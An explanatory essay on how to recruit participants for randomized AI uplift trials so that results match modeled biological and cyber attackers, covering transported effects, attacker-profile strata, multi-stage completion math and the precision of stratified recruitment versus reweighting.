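# Recruiting participants for AI uplift trials to match modeled attackers

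## What an uplift trial estimates and whom it needs to represent

An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. AI developers and governments use some of these trials to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Attackers don't volunteer for these trials, so students and professionals take part instead, and their results inform decisions about people who may have quite different skills. One remedy is for researchers to model who might attempt an attack, then recruit set numbers of people whose skills match that model.

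Evaluators can also study misuse through automated tests, which put questions to the AI system alone, and red-teaming, in which experts probe it by hand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies uplift trials as the one method of the three that directly measures what the model adds to human performance. The word "uplift" implies a gain, but Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call it a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

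### What random assignment secures

In the basic design, researchers recruit participants and randomly assign them to two groups, or arms. One arm gets the AI system and the other works without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Both attempt the same tasks, and assessors score the results, ideally without knowing which arm each came from. The difference between the two success rates is the estimated effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 77 novices had large language models (the systems behind chatbots) plus the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. In a cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet-only arm. The estimated uplift was 13.5 percentage points, though chance could still plausibly explain it. Trials can also measure scores instead of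 pass rates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy on computer-based problems.

Participants differ in ways that nobody can fully list, such as how steady their hands are, how patiently they read protocols, and whether they already know how to question a chatbot. Random assignment balances these traits across the two arms on average, including the traits that nobody measured. If the arms then differ in performance by more than chance would explain, AI access is the likely cause.

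Random assignment happens after people join a trial, so it has no influence on who joins. Two arms can closely resemble each other and be equally unlike the attackers. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the arms were well balanced, but 81 percent of the participants were undergraduates, all recruited in greater Boston. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues, 2019) sets out five conditions for applying a trial result to another population. Randomization satisfies two of them, that the arms are comparable and that each participant has a chance of landing in either one. It doesn't help meet the two conditions that relate participants to the outside population.

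Stratified randomization is easily confused with stratified recruitment. In stratified randomization, researchers sort the people already enrolled, by laboratory experience for instance, and randomly assign them to arms within each group. This keeps the arms balanced on experience but does not change how many experienced people are in the trial.

### The sample effect and the target effect

The sample effect in an uplift trial is the average effect among the people who took part. The target effect is the average among the people to whom the conclusion will apply, here the modeled attackers. Statisticians call these the sample and target average treatment effects, and *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016) defines both this way.

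To compute the target effect one needs a description of the attackers. An attacker profile is a described type of would-be attacker, defined by traits such as training, hands-on experience, resources and skill with AI. An attacker model is a set of such profiles with an assumed share of attempts for each. Researchers can sort both attackers and volunteers into strata, meaning groups of people who share the relevant traits, and write

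$$\text{target effect} = \sum_h w_h \left(p_h^{\text{AI}} - p_h^{\text{no AI}}\right)$$

where $w_h$ is the share of stratum $h$ in the attacker model and the two $p$ terms are that stratum's success rates with and without AI. The formula is a simple case of the one that Dahabreh and colleagues use, in which one averages the trial's trait-specific outcomes over the traits of the target population. If both arms have the same mix of people, the sample effect has the same form, with $w_h$ replaced by $s_h$, the stratum's share of the participants.

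Suppose that a trial has just two strata, with these invented numbers:

| | Novices | People with laboratory experience |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 80% | 20% |
| Share of attacker model | 40% | 60% |
| Success without AI | 5% | 30% |
| Success with AI | 10% | 50% |
| Uplift | 5 points | 20 points |

The sample effect is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20, or 8 points. The target effect is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20, or 14 points. The trial was run correctly, but its headline figure is little more than half the target effect, which is the number a decision-maker would want.

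With two strata the gap between the averages reduces to a product:

$$\text{target} - \text{sample} = (w_1 - s_1)(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the uplift in each stratum. With experienced people as stratum 1, that is 0.4 × 15, the 6 points above. If either factor is zero, the gap disappears. Had AI raised success by 8 points in both groups, any mix of participants would have given 8 points. Had the participants already matched the attacker model, the unequal effects would have done no harm. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, derive the same structure for a trait that nobody measured: under a linear model, the bias equals the strength with which the trait alters the effect times its imbalance between trial and target. So a sample that looks nothing like the attackers is not by that fact alone a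 biased one. The mismatch has to be in a trait that changes how much AI helps.

Whether an effect varies between groups also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the example, success rises from 10 to 18 percent in the sample, a ratio of 1.8, and from 20 to 34 percent among the modeled attackers, a ratio of 1.7. The uplift is therefore larger among the modeled attackers in percentage points (14 versus 8) but smaller as a ratio. Published trials often lead with ratios, as Zhang and colleagues do when they report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls. To work out how many more attempts would succeed, a reader also needs the underlying success rates.

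The table illustrates only one way AI's effect could vary with skill. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite, a trial of AI assistance in code review where inexperienced reviewers gain the most and are also the easiest to recruit, so the trial overstates the benefit for working engineers. For cyberattacks, the nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) show no uniform pattern of AI helping either low-level or high-level attackers more, though their inputs are tentative estimates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names domain expertise and skill with AI as the traits most likely to matter. That seems reasonable, but direct evidence from uplift trials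 is thin.

Hong and colleagues tested whether prior biology or chatbot experience changed the effect in their cell culture task, and found no sign that either did. But they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on work in the relevant techniques, so their test can show little about the difference between beginners and trained laboratory workers, which is the difference the table depends on.

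### Two remedies for the same gap

Researchers can close the gap during recruitment or in the analysis. Post-hoc reweighting, done in the analysis, weights each participant by their stratum's share of the attacker model divided by its share of the sample. In a trial of 110 people with the mix above, each of the 88 novices would have a weight of 0.5 and each of the 22 experienced participants a weight of 3. The result is a transported estimate, which is the trial's effect recalculated for the modeled attackers.

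The alternative is to set the composition in advance. The same trial would enroll 44 novices and 66 people with laboratory experience, and its unweighted average would then estimate the target effect. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues, 2022) lists both study design and later analysis as ways to address this kind of bias in medical trials. A team can use both, since it can recruit by stratum and still reweight if the attacker model changes after the trial.

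Frattini and colleagues used a simulation to test whether analysts can correct for an unrepresentative sample after a trial. They created 1,000 artificial developers and made inexperienced ones more likely to enter the trial, so that about 175 took part. The true average effect was 16.7 on their performance scale. Across 50 runs, the unadjusted difference between arms was far above that value. With reweighting, the true value fell within the middle half of the estimates. The same was true of a method that models the outcome from experience, and its estimates varied much less. The simulation's conditions favored both methods, because experience was the only trait that changed the effect and the analysts knew its distribution in the target population. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw post-hoc analysis as a useful complement to good design but not a substitute for it.

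Recruiting by stratum and reweighting estimate the same quantity. Reweighting gives a noisier estimate when a few participants are heavily weighted, and it cannot correct for a group missing from the sample, a gap that recruiting by stratum can prevent.

### What both remedies assume

Both remedies treat a volunteer as a stand-in for an attacker in the same stratum. They assume that, within a stratum, whether someone belongs to the trial or to the target population is unrelated to how much AI would help them. Dahabreh and colleagues state this assumption for the average outcome in each arm, so that volunteers and attackers with the same traits would succeed equally often, both with and without AI. Frattini and colleagues also give a weaker version, which covers only the difference between the arms. Suppose attackers are more persistent than volunteers and succeed 10 percentage points more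 often both with and without AI. The estimate of uplift in percentage points would still be correct, but the estimated success rates would be too low and any ratio computed from them would be wrong.

Paskov and colleagues report that the students, professionals and domain experts who stand in for attackers differ from them systematically in motivation, incentives and constraints. Researchers cannot adjust for malicious intent by making it a stratum, because each stratum has to contain both volunteers and attackers, and intent separates the two groups completely. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) excludes such traits from adjustment for this reason. Its example is applying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics, where hospital type cannot be an adjustment variable. Researchers therefore have to assume that malicious intent does not change the uplift among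 people of equal skill, or work out how wrong that assumption could be.

Asiaee and colleagues offer a way to do the latter. Suppose that a one-unit difference on some scale of determination changes the uplift by at most 5 points, and that attackers differ from volunteers in the same stratum by at most one unit on average. The target effect in the example then lies within 5 points of 14, between 9 and 19. Both limits are judgments that no trial supplies, but putting numbers on them at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption.

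Stratifying by a stand-in trait has a related weakness. Recruiters might sort people by degree when the degree matters only because it usually comes with hands-on practice. The uplift for degree-holders then carries over only if attackers with degrees have had about as much practice as the volunteers with degrees. *External Validity* (2015) gives a similar example, in which the effect at a given level of skill may differ between two populations if the link between age and skill differs.

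The other shared assumption is that every stratum with weight in the attacker model contains participants in each arm. Ling and colleagues give the example of a trial that enrolled only people with a body mass index above 35, from which no adjustment can yield the effect in people below that threshold. Likewise, the entry rule used by Hong and colleagues leaves no experienced laboratory workers to weight upward. An analyst could extend a trend from beginners to experts, but no data from experts would support the resulting estimate. Recruitment has a clear advantage over weighting here, because a recruiter who sees an empty stratum before the trial can try to fill it.

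Even if the sample fits well, the target effect is only the change in the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats that chance as one of four factors in total risk, along with the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack. The formula for the target effect also holds the shares $w_h$ fixed. If AI leads many more novices to attempt attacks, the mix of attempts shifts, and a trial that gives all participants the same task can't detect this.

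### How uplift trials choose participants now

Current practice is some way from either remedy. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 studies, 15 of them randomized trials. Researchers recruited mainly by convenience sampling, enrolling whomever they could reach through partner organizations, social media or targeted outreach. Samples ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 people, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000.

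Only seven of the 16 studies concerned misuse by an attacker, so the median describes uplift research in general, including work on medicine and software engineering. The interviewees were recruited largely through referrals, and just one worked at an AI company, so the interviews mostly leave out the companies' internal trials. The median still gives a sense of scale. A trial of 110 people has about 55 in each arm, and if an attacker model had five equally common profiles, each profile would have about 11 people per arm.

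Convenience also skews the sample toward certain groups. Advertisements at universities bring in students. Trials run inside a company or a government program recruit whoever is available there. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, cautions against both of these sources because AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and participants with security clearances may have domain knowledge that many attackers lack. In each case the shares $s_h$ depend on who was easy to reach, so they would resemble the shares in an attacker model only by chance.

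## Turning attacker profiles into recruitment strata

A recruiter needs two things from an attacker model: a description of each profile, and the profile's share of attempts, which is the $w_h$ in the formula for the target effect. If profile $h$ has $n_h$ active attackers who each make $a_h$ attempts a year, its share is

$$w_h = \frac{n_h a_h}{\sum_k n_k a_k}$$

There is reasonable evidence for the descriptions and very little for the shares.

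### Evidence for an attacker model

Records of past plots are the natural place to look for counts. One of them is the Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors database, or POICN, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report an uplift study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, and they used POICN to work out how often real plots had come to anything:

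| Type of plot | Plots with apparent intent to release | Reached actual use | Caused 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

These counts leave out vague early plots and cases where someone held a weapon only to make threats. They sort plots by weapon and outcome, not by the plotters' training, so they give success rates but not the share of plots that fit each attacker profile. A researcher could code each plotter's background, but the resulting shares would be rough. If 20 percent of the 89 biological plots involved people with laboratory experience, sampling error alone would put the true share between about 12 and 28 percent. That range also assumes the known plots are a random sample of all plots, but nobody has a record of the undetected ones, and careful, skilled people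 are presumably harder to detect. Most of the known plots probably also predate capable chatbots, which may change who makes an attempt.

Case histories give more detail about individual attackers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had expert skills and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members made a chemical weapon but used it poorly. Case histories can therefore show that a group was strong at one stage of an attack and weak at another.

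People write case histories about attacks that succeeded, so the histories can overrepresent skilled attackers. Suppose novices make 90 percent of attempts and succeed 3 percent of the time, while skilled people make the other 10 percent and succeed 33 percent of the time. Skilled people will then carry out 55 percent of the successful attacks, and anyone who reads only those histories will overestimate skilled people's share of attempts more than fivefold. Counting everyone who has the skill would be no better. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

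Where records are missing, researchers can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking specialists for numerical estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used a cyberattack scenario that begins with the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, the two quantities in the formula above. But the experts in that study estimated only the probability that an attacker with access to the AI would succeed at one step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes work by Righetti on bioterrorism that combines elicitation with historical studies and forecasting to estimate probability and damage. Researchers could instead ask experts directly for shares of attempts. The answers would be informed guesses, but the spread between experts would show how uncertain the shares are.

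Two of the four factors in quantitative risk models are the ones needed here, the number of attackers and the number of attempts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), modelers estimate each factor without AI, ask experts how AI would change it, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values from each estimate's range. The number of attackers is hard to set when AI creates a new class of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that beginners who could not attempt an attack before have a baseline of zero attackers and zero attempts. A modeler can't scale zero up by a percentage, so they have to choose an absolute number.

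In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they assumed their cybercrime attack volumes, fitting them so that the total harm matches an outside estimate of about $500 billion a year. They assign no volume to biological attacks. They argue that wrong estimates for cyberattacks can eventually be corrected against incident data, whereas there is no modern record against which to check estimates for sophisticated biological attacks. Shares from such a model therefore deserve more trust for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, but even the cyberattack shares are provisional.

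AI developers also describe attackers in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which model capabilities would trigger extra safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collected the wording from twelve developers as of April 2026. Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, and, at a higher threshold, to expert-backed teams with moderate resources. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and its higher biological threshold concerns experts. Google DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources but does not specify their training. Microsoft equates expertise with PhD-level education. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe attackers.

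Some of this wording may change. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic considers its lower threshold too loosely specified to apply with confidence. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing one on September 1. A framework gives recruiters a good reason to include a profile, because the developer has said that uplift to such people would matter, but it does not indicate how many attempts those people make.

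Researchers can use this evidence to define the strata and treat each stratum's share of attackers as a range. In the two-stratum example from the previous section, people with laboratory experience made up 60 percent of the attacker model, and the target effect was 14 percentage points. The effect would be 9.5 points if their share were 30 percent and 17 points if it were 80 percent. A trial that recruits enough people in both strata can report all three figures, so readers can use the one for the attacker model they find most credible.

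### From a profile to enrollment criteria

An invented profile might describe someone with a science degree and a few months of laboratory work who uses chatbots daily, has little money, works alone and can spend half a year on the project. The first step is to list these traits in a standard form. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* offers six headings (technical skill with AI, prior domain knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time), each with four or five tiers. The headings vary independently, so a small extremist cell might have little money and no special facilities but plenty of knowledge and time.

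The six headings yield 12,500 possible combinations, and a trial of 110 people can't recruit for more than a handful. Recruiters can drop most of the combinations because they need to match only the traits that change how much AI helps. Money and equipment may well be among these traits, but researchers can provide them to any participant. Gupta and colleagues, for example, gave everyone working on the same type of weapon the same imaginary budget. Researchers can similarly assign organization by having participants work alone or in teams.

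That leaves domain knowledge and AI proficiency, which participants bring with them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring both before assigning participants to arms. If researchers measured AI proficiency after the trial, the participants who had spent weeks using the AI would score higher because of the trial itself.

Recruiters can measure domain knowledge mainly by coursework, hands-on hours or a skills pretest. Coursework is the easiest to check, because it appears on a transcript, but it is a poor measure of practical laboratory skill. The taxonomy uses the scholar Ouagrham-Gormley's category of "sub-expert" for people with advanced theoretical knowledge and no practical experience of weapons development. Sorting applicants by degree level would put a theorist and an experienced laboratory worker in the same stratum. Hands-on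 hours separate them better, though applicants have to recall them honestly. A pretest of short, harmless tasks from the same field measures ability directly, but it takes more staff time, and an applicant who wants a place reserved for novices can fail it on purpose. Recruiters can guard against this by checking pretest results against work history.

The right measure also depends on the task. Coursework or a written test may be enough for a trial where participants answer questions on a computer, but in a laboratory trial the measure should be hands-on work.

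AI proficiency needs to be measured separately, because an excellent biologist may be bad at using chatbots. The taxonomy's five tiers range from people who write prompts in existing tools, through people who run their own models and build systems around them, to people who change a model's parameters or advance the field. Nearly all volunteers would fall into the lowest tier, and people in the higher tiers would have little chance to use their additional skills in a trial that supplies only a chatbot. It would be more useful to separate participants who prompt well from those who prompt badly.

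Gupta and colleagues recorded prior experience with language models at registration so that they could balance it across their groups. But frequency of use is a poor measure of skill, because someone can use a chatbot every day for email and never learn to question its answers. A better test would give applicants a chatbot and a harmless problem from an unrelated field, then score the results, including whether applicants supplied the relevant details, asked useful follow-up questions and caught the chatbot's mistakes. If the field were related, the test would partly measure domain knowledge again.

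Cut points divide these scores into strata, and they should fall where the effect of AI is likely to change. The time people need to learn different skills gives some idea of where that is. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. It puts basic manual techniques at days with supervision and weeks without it. Following a whole protocol and recognizing common failures take weeks to months, adapting a protocol takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. These figures are experienced scientists' estimates, not measurements, but they suggest cuts at about one month and two years of hands-on work, both of which a cut based on degrees would miss.

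Three bands of experience and two of AI proficiency make six strata. With 110 participants split equally, each stratum would have about 18 people, or about nine per arm. Merging the top two experience bands would leave four strata with about 14 people per arm, but it would put people with three months of experience in the same stratum as people with ten years. The attacker model also has to include the share of attackers in each combination of experience and AI proficiency. If 40 percent of attackers have laboratory experience and 50 percent are proficient with AI, the share with both could be anything from zero to 40 percent.

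For the invented profile, the conversion looks like this:

| Trait in the profile | How a trial can reproduce it |
|---|---|
| Science degree and a few months in a laboratory | Recruit people with one month to two years of hands-on work, confirmed by a pretest |
| Daily chatbot use | Recruit people who score above the cut on an AI proficiency test |
| Little money | Give every participant the same small budget |
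| Works alone | Have participants work individually |
| Can spend half a year | Run the trial for as long as is practical |
| Intends harm and hides it | Imitate in part through the trial's rules |

Recruitment doesn't help with the last two rows. No ethical trial can enroll people for their malicious intent, and role-play is a weak substitute. Gupta and colleagues gave participants about a page on an imagined attacker's life and motives, which may have helped them plan from the attacker's point of view but can't have given them the attacker's determination. Attackers also have to work in secret. Asking a friend or professor for advice, as a student can, would risk exposure, so AI may be worth more to an attacker simply because it replaces those conversations. Researchers can forbid outside help in both arms, but participants still won't work under fear of arrest.

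Whether a trial can test persistence over months depends partly on its budget. The planning sessions in the study by Gupta and colleagues lasted six hours, or ten over two days for participants who returned. The researchers told their expert graders not to penalize brief plans, since a real attacker might have weeks or months to fill in the details. That instruction may correct for a short write-up, but graders still can't tell whether a person would have given up in the third month or whether AI would have kept them going. Long persistence can also move an attacker into a different stratum. If Jia and colleagues are right about basic techniques, someone who starts with no experience could reach the middle band well before six months.

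### Near-threshold profiles

Near-threshold profiles, those whose chance of completing the whole task chain rises most for a given gain in skill, deserve more attention than their share of attempts suggests. In an artificial chain of five independent stages that must all succeed, a person with the same chance $p$ of success at each stage has a $p^5$ chance of completing the chain.

| Success rate at each stage | Chance of completing all five | Gain if each stage rises by 0.1 | Gain if the odds at each stage double |
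|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 4.7 points | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 33% | 26 points | 23 points |
| 0.9 | 59% | 41 points | 17 points |
| 0.99 | 95% | Not possible | 2.4 points |

Someone who passes each of five stages 20 percent of the time gains almost nothing from improving to 30 percent, because passing one stage more often helps little when they will probably fail another. Improving from 80 to 90 percent raises the chance of passing all five by 26 percentage points, over a hundred times as much, because this person was already likely to pass the other four. The slope of $p^5$ is $5p^4$, where $p^4$ is the chance of passing those other four stages.

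The order reverses when uplift is measured as a ratio. Completion becomes 7.6 times as likely for the weakest person in this comparison, but only 1.8 times as likely for the person who starts at 0.8.

Equal additions of 0.1 keep producing larger gains all the way to certainty, and then there is no room left. Even perfect help can add only 5 points for someone who starts at 0.99. Gains in skill also tend to buy less near the top, since the remaining failures are the stubborn ones. The last column represents this by doubling the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. Doubling the odds takes a stage from 0.5 to 0.67 but only from 0.9 to 0.95. If skill works in this way, a small gain raises completion in proportion to

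$$5p^5(1-p)$$

which peaks at $p = 5/6$. A person at that point passes each stage about 83 percent of the time and completes the whole chain about 40 percent of the time. With $k$ stages the peak is at $k/(k+1)$, so longer chains make the near-threshold person more skilled.

In the same example, if the success rate at each stage is 0.2, about one person in 3,000 would complete the chain. A trial with 55 people per arm would almost certainly record no completions in either arm, so researchers who want to study people at this skill level have to score each stage separately and calculate the completion rate from the results.

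Stages are seldom independent in practice, because someone with manual skill and good judgment will tend to do well at all of them. Suppose a stratum averages 0.5 at each stage, with half its members at 0.2 and half at 0.8. Its completion rate is 16 percent, compared with 3.1 percent if every member were at 0.5. Adding 0.1 at every stage raises the rate by 13 points instead of 4.7, and nearly all of the gain comes from the more skilled half. In the extreme case, the people who pass one stage are exactly the people who pass them all. Completion then equals $p$, adding 0.1 raises it by 10 points for any profile with $p$ of at most 0.9, and no profile is closer to the threshold than another.

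Anterola and colleagues account for correlation between stages by defining each stage's success rate among people who have passed all the earlier stages. Multiplying those rates gives the correct overall completion rate whether or not the stages are correlated. If researchers instead test everyone on every stage and multiply the results as though the stages were unrelated, they will underestimate completion if skill carries over from one stage to the next. For recruitment, the half-and-half stratum shows the risk of using broad bands, whose averages can hide a group near the threshold.

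A person may also be strong at four stages and weak at one. With success rates of 0.8 at four stages and 0.1 at the fifth, the chance of completing all five is 4.1 percent. Raising all four strong stages to 0.9 adds 2.5 percentage points, whereas raising the weak one to 0.2 adds 4.1. Anterola and colleagues argue that language models mostly help with the stages that depend on information, while practical and physical difficulties keep completion rates low, although they expect AI tools and laboratory automation to reduce those difficulties too. A pretest that produces one overall score would not show which stage is weak. Researchers should test the main skills separately and look for people with a single weakness that AI could fix.

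### The dispute over unskilled and skilled participants

Gupta and colleagues recruited from a narrow band of people with a little relevant education. They excluded people with no training, arguing that such people can't act on a model's instructions and face so many barriers along the chain that success would be implausible even with a capable model. They set no minimum level of education for the nuclear domain, reasoning that introductory courses teach little about weapons and that the scenario did not depend on academic knowledge.

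The five-stage example supports excluding untrained people as long as AI gives them only modest help. Raising their success rate at each stage from 0.2 to 0.3 adds only 0.2 percentage points to their chance of completing all five. But if AI raised it from 0.2 to 0.6, they would gain 7.7 points, more than someone going from 0.5 to 0.6. A trial could test whether untrained people can act on good instructions, but only if it includes them. The learning times given by Jia and colleagues also weaken the case for exclusion. If a few months of practice alone take a determined beginner from 0.2 to 0.5, the same 0.1 increase from AI would then add 4.7 points instead of 0.2. A small stratum of untrained people would be enough to check whether their stage success rates are as low as expected.

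Gupta and colleagues also argue for excluding people with medium or high skill because they could already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would mix existing ability with AI's contribution and inflate the measured effect. This is mostly mistaken for a comparison between randomized arms, because experts in both arms have the same existing ability, and subtracting one arm's results from the other's removes it. At a stage success rate of 0.8, the 33 percent who would have completed the chain without AI appear in both arms, so the 26-point difference between the arms is due to AI. Including experts who were already close to perfect would make the average effect smaller.

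The argument does hold for some of the study's other criteria. One of them compares the estimated success of AI-assisted plans with historical success rates from POICN, without subtracting the results of people who had no AI. Experts would raise the estimate whether or not the model helped them. Leaving experts out of that calculation would fix this, and they could still take part in the trial.

It's also doubtful that people of medium skill are already capable. With a success rate of 0.5 to 0.8 at each stage, they would complete a five-stage chain only 3 to 33 percent of the time, and they have the most to gain from assistance. None of the 89 biological plots in POICN caused 100 or more casualties, which is some evidence of limited skill, though a lack of ambition or good police work could also explain it.

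Gupta and colleagues' other argument is stronger. They say that safety frameworks are mostly about whether a model newly enables people who posed no credible threat before, and a trial of experts can't test that. Yet their upper limit on participants' expertise is stricter than some frameworks imply. They excluded anyone with a biology degree from the biological part of the study, whereas Anthropic's lower threshold gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background. The higher thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern experts, and Anterola and colleagues complain that the focus on novices makes it hard to tell when a model is approaching those thresholds.

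Other critics of novice-only trials argue that uplift to skilled people matters more, because some of the best-known attackers were highly trained. They also say that a trial of novices gives a late warning, since skilled people will get useful work out of a new model sooner than beginners. In the five-stage example, equal help at every stage greatly favors skilled people, but AI may not help everyone equally. If it adds only 0.02 to the chance of success at each stage for someone who starts at 0.8, their chance of completing all five rises by 4.3 percentage points. That is slightly less than the 4.7 points that someone who starts at 0.5 gains from an extra 0.1 per stage. Critics who infer large expert uplift from experts' greater ability are also assuming how much AI helps experts.

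The number of people who fit each profile also matters, because a profile's contribution to added risk is its share of attempts multiplied by its uplift. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States awarded 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, about 13 times Transformer's figure for new PhDs per year. Suppose, without any evidence, that people in both groups are equally likely to attempt an attack, so degree-holders make 13 attempts for every one by a PhD-holder. Suppose also that an attack requires success at five independent steps. If AI raises the chance of success at each step from 0.8 to 0.9 for the PhD-holder and from 0.5 to 0.6 for the degree-holders, the PhD-holder accounts for 0.26 additional successes and the degree-holders for 0.60. If the degree-holders instead go from 0.3 to 0.4, they add only 0.10, and the PhD-holder accounts for most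 of the added risk.

Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how well each group performs without AI and how much AI changes that performance. A trial can measure both, but only for the groups it enrolls. A team testing whether a model has crossed a threshold for novices can reasonably leave out experts, provided it reports the result as answering only that question. A team estimating the average effect across an attacker model needs participants from every profile that makes up a meaningful share of it, including the partly trained people whom Gupta and colleagues excluded and who tend to be overlooked in comparisons of novices and experts.

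## How much precision stratified recruitment buys

A team that wants participants from every profile must decide how many of each to enroll. Recruiting by stratum and reweighting volunteers both estimate the target effect, so the choice between them depends largely on how far off each estimate is likely to be by chance. The usual measure is the standard error, the square root of the estimate's variance, which is roughly the size of a typical error.

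### The variance of a transported estimate

Suppose that $n_h$ people from stratum $h$ take part, half of them in each arm, and that each person either passes or fails. Write $p_{h1}$ for the stratum's success rate with AI and $p_{h0}$ for its rate without. A success rate $p$ estimated from $m$ people has variance $p(1-p)/m$, and the variance of a difference between two independent rates is the sum of their variances. With $n_h/2$ people per arm, the stratum's estimated uplift therefore has variance

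$$\frac{p_{h1}(1-p_{h1})}{n_h/2} + \frac{p_{h0}(1-p_{h0})}{n_h/2} = \frac{2S_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad S_h^2 = p_{h1}(1-p_{h1}) + p_{h0}(1-p_{h0})$$

The transported estimate multiplies each stratum's uplift by its share of the attacker model, $w_h$, and adds up the results. Multiplying an estimate by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so

$$\text{variance} = \sum_h w_h^2\,\frac{2S_h^2}{n_h}$$

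Tian, Ren and Ma (2026), in *Balancing Covariates in Survey Experiments*, derive a more general version that allows arms of unequal size. It also subtracts a small term when researchers enroll a large fraction of the population they study, which can't happen here because nobody samples from the attackers themselves. The formula treats participants as random draws from the attackers in their stratum, so it covers only chance error and leaves out any bias within strata.

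An invented example with 150 participants and three strata shows how much the stratum sizes matter:

| | Novices | Partly trained | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacker model | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Share of volunteers | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Success without AI | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Success with AI | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| Uplift | 5 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| $S_h^2$ | 0.1375 | 0.4 | 0.4775 |

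The average effect among the volunteers is 9 percentage points, and the target effect is 14. Without stratified recruitment, a team would enroll 105 novices, 30 partly trained people and 15 experienced people. Reweighting their results gives an estimate centered on 14, with a standard error of 10.1 points. Proportional allocation, which recruits each stratum in proportion to its share of the attacker model, would enroll 45, 60 and 45 people respectively and cut the standard error to 6.8 points.

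Most of the difference comes from the 15 experienced volunteers. They are a tenth of the sample but represent 30 percent of the attackers, and they account for 56 percent of the variance of the reweighted estimate. The 105 novices account for about 2 percent, so adding more novices would barely reduce the variance.

If the estimate were exactly 14 points, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −6 to 34 with reweighted volunteers and from about 1 to 27 with proportional allocation. Both intervals are wide, but the second excludes zero, which suggests that AI helps. The reweighting team would need about 334 volunteers to match the precision of 150 proportionally recruited people.

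The loss can also be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of ideally allocated participants that would give the same precision. It is 64 for the 150 reweighted volunteers and 142 for the proportional sample. A common shortcut calculates it from the weights alone and gives 82 for the volunteers, which is too high here because the shortcut assumes that outcomes vary equally in every stratum. The people with the largest weights have more variable outcomes than the novices.

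Tipton and Mamakos (2023) point out in *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* that an adjusted estimate can have a much larger standard error than the biased one it replaces, and that researchers seldom discuss this. In the example, the volunteers' unweighted average has a standard error of 5.5 points, but it centers on 9 instead of 14. Combining the 5-point bias with the chance error gives a typical miss of 7.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the reweighted estimate. With 150 volunteers, then, reweighting would on average make the estimate less accurate. More volunteers reduce chance error but not bias, so reweighting is better above about 435 volunteers. Proportional recruitment does better than either at 150, with no bias from the mix of strata and a typical miss of 6.8 points.

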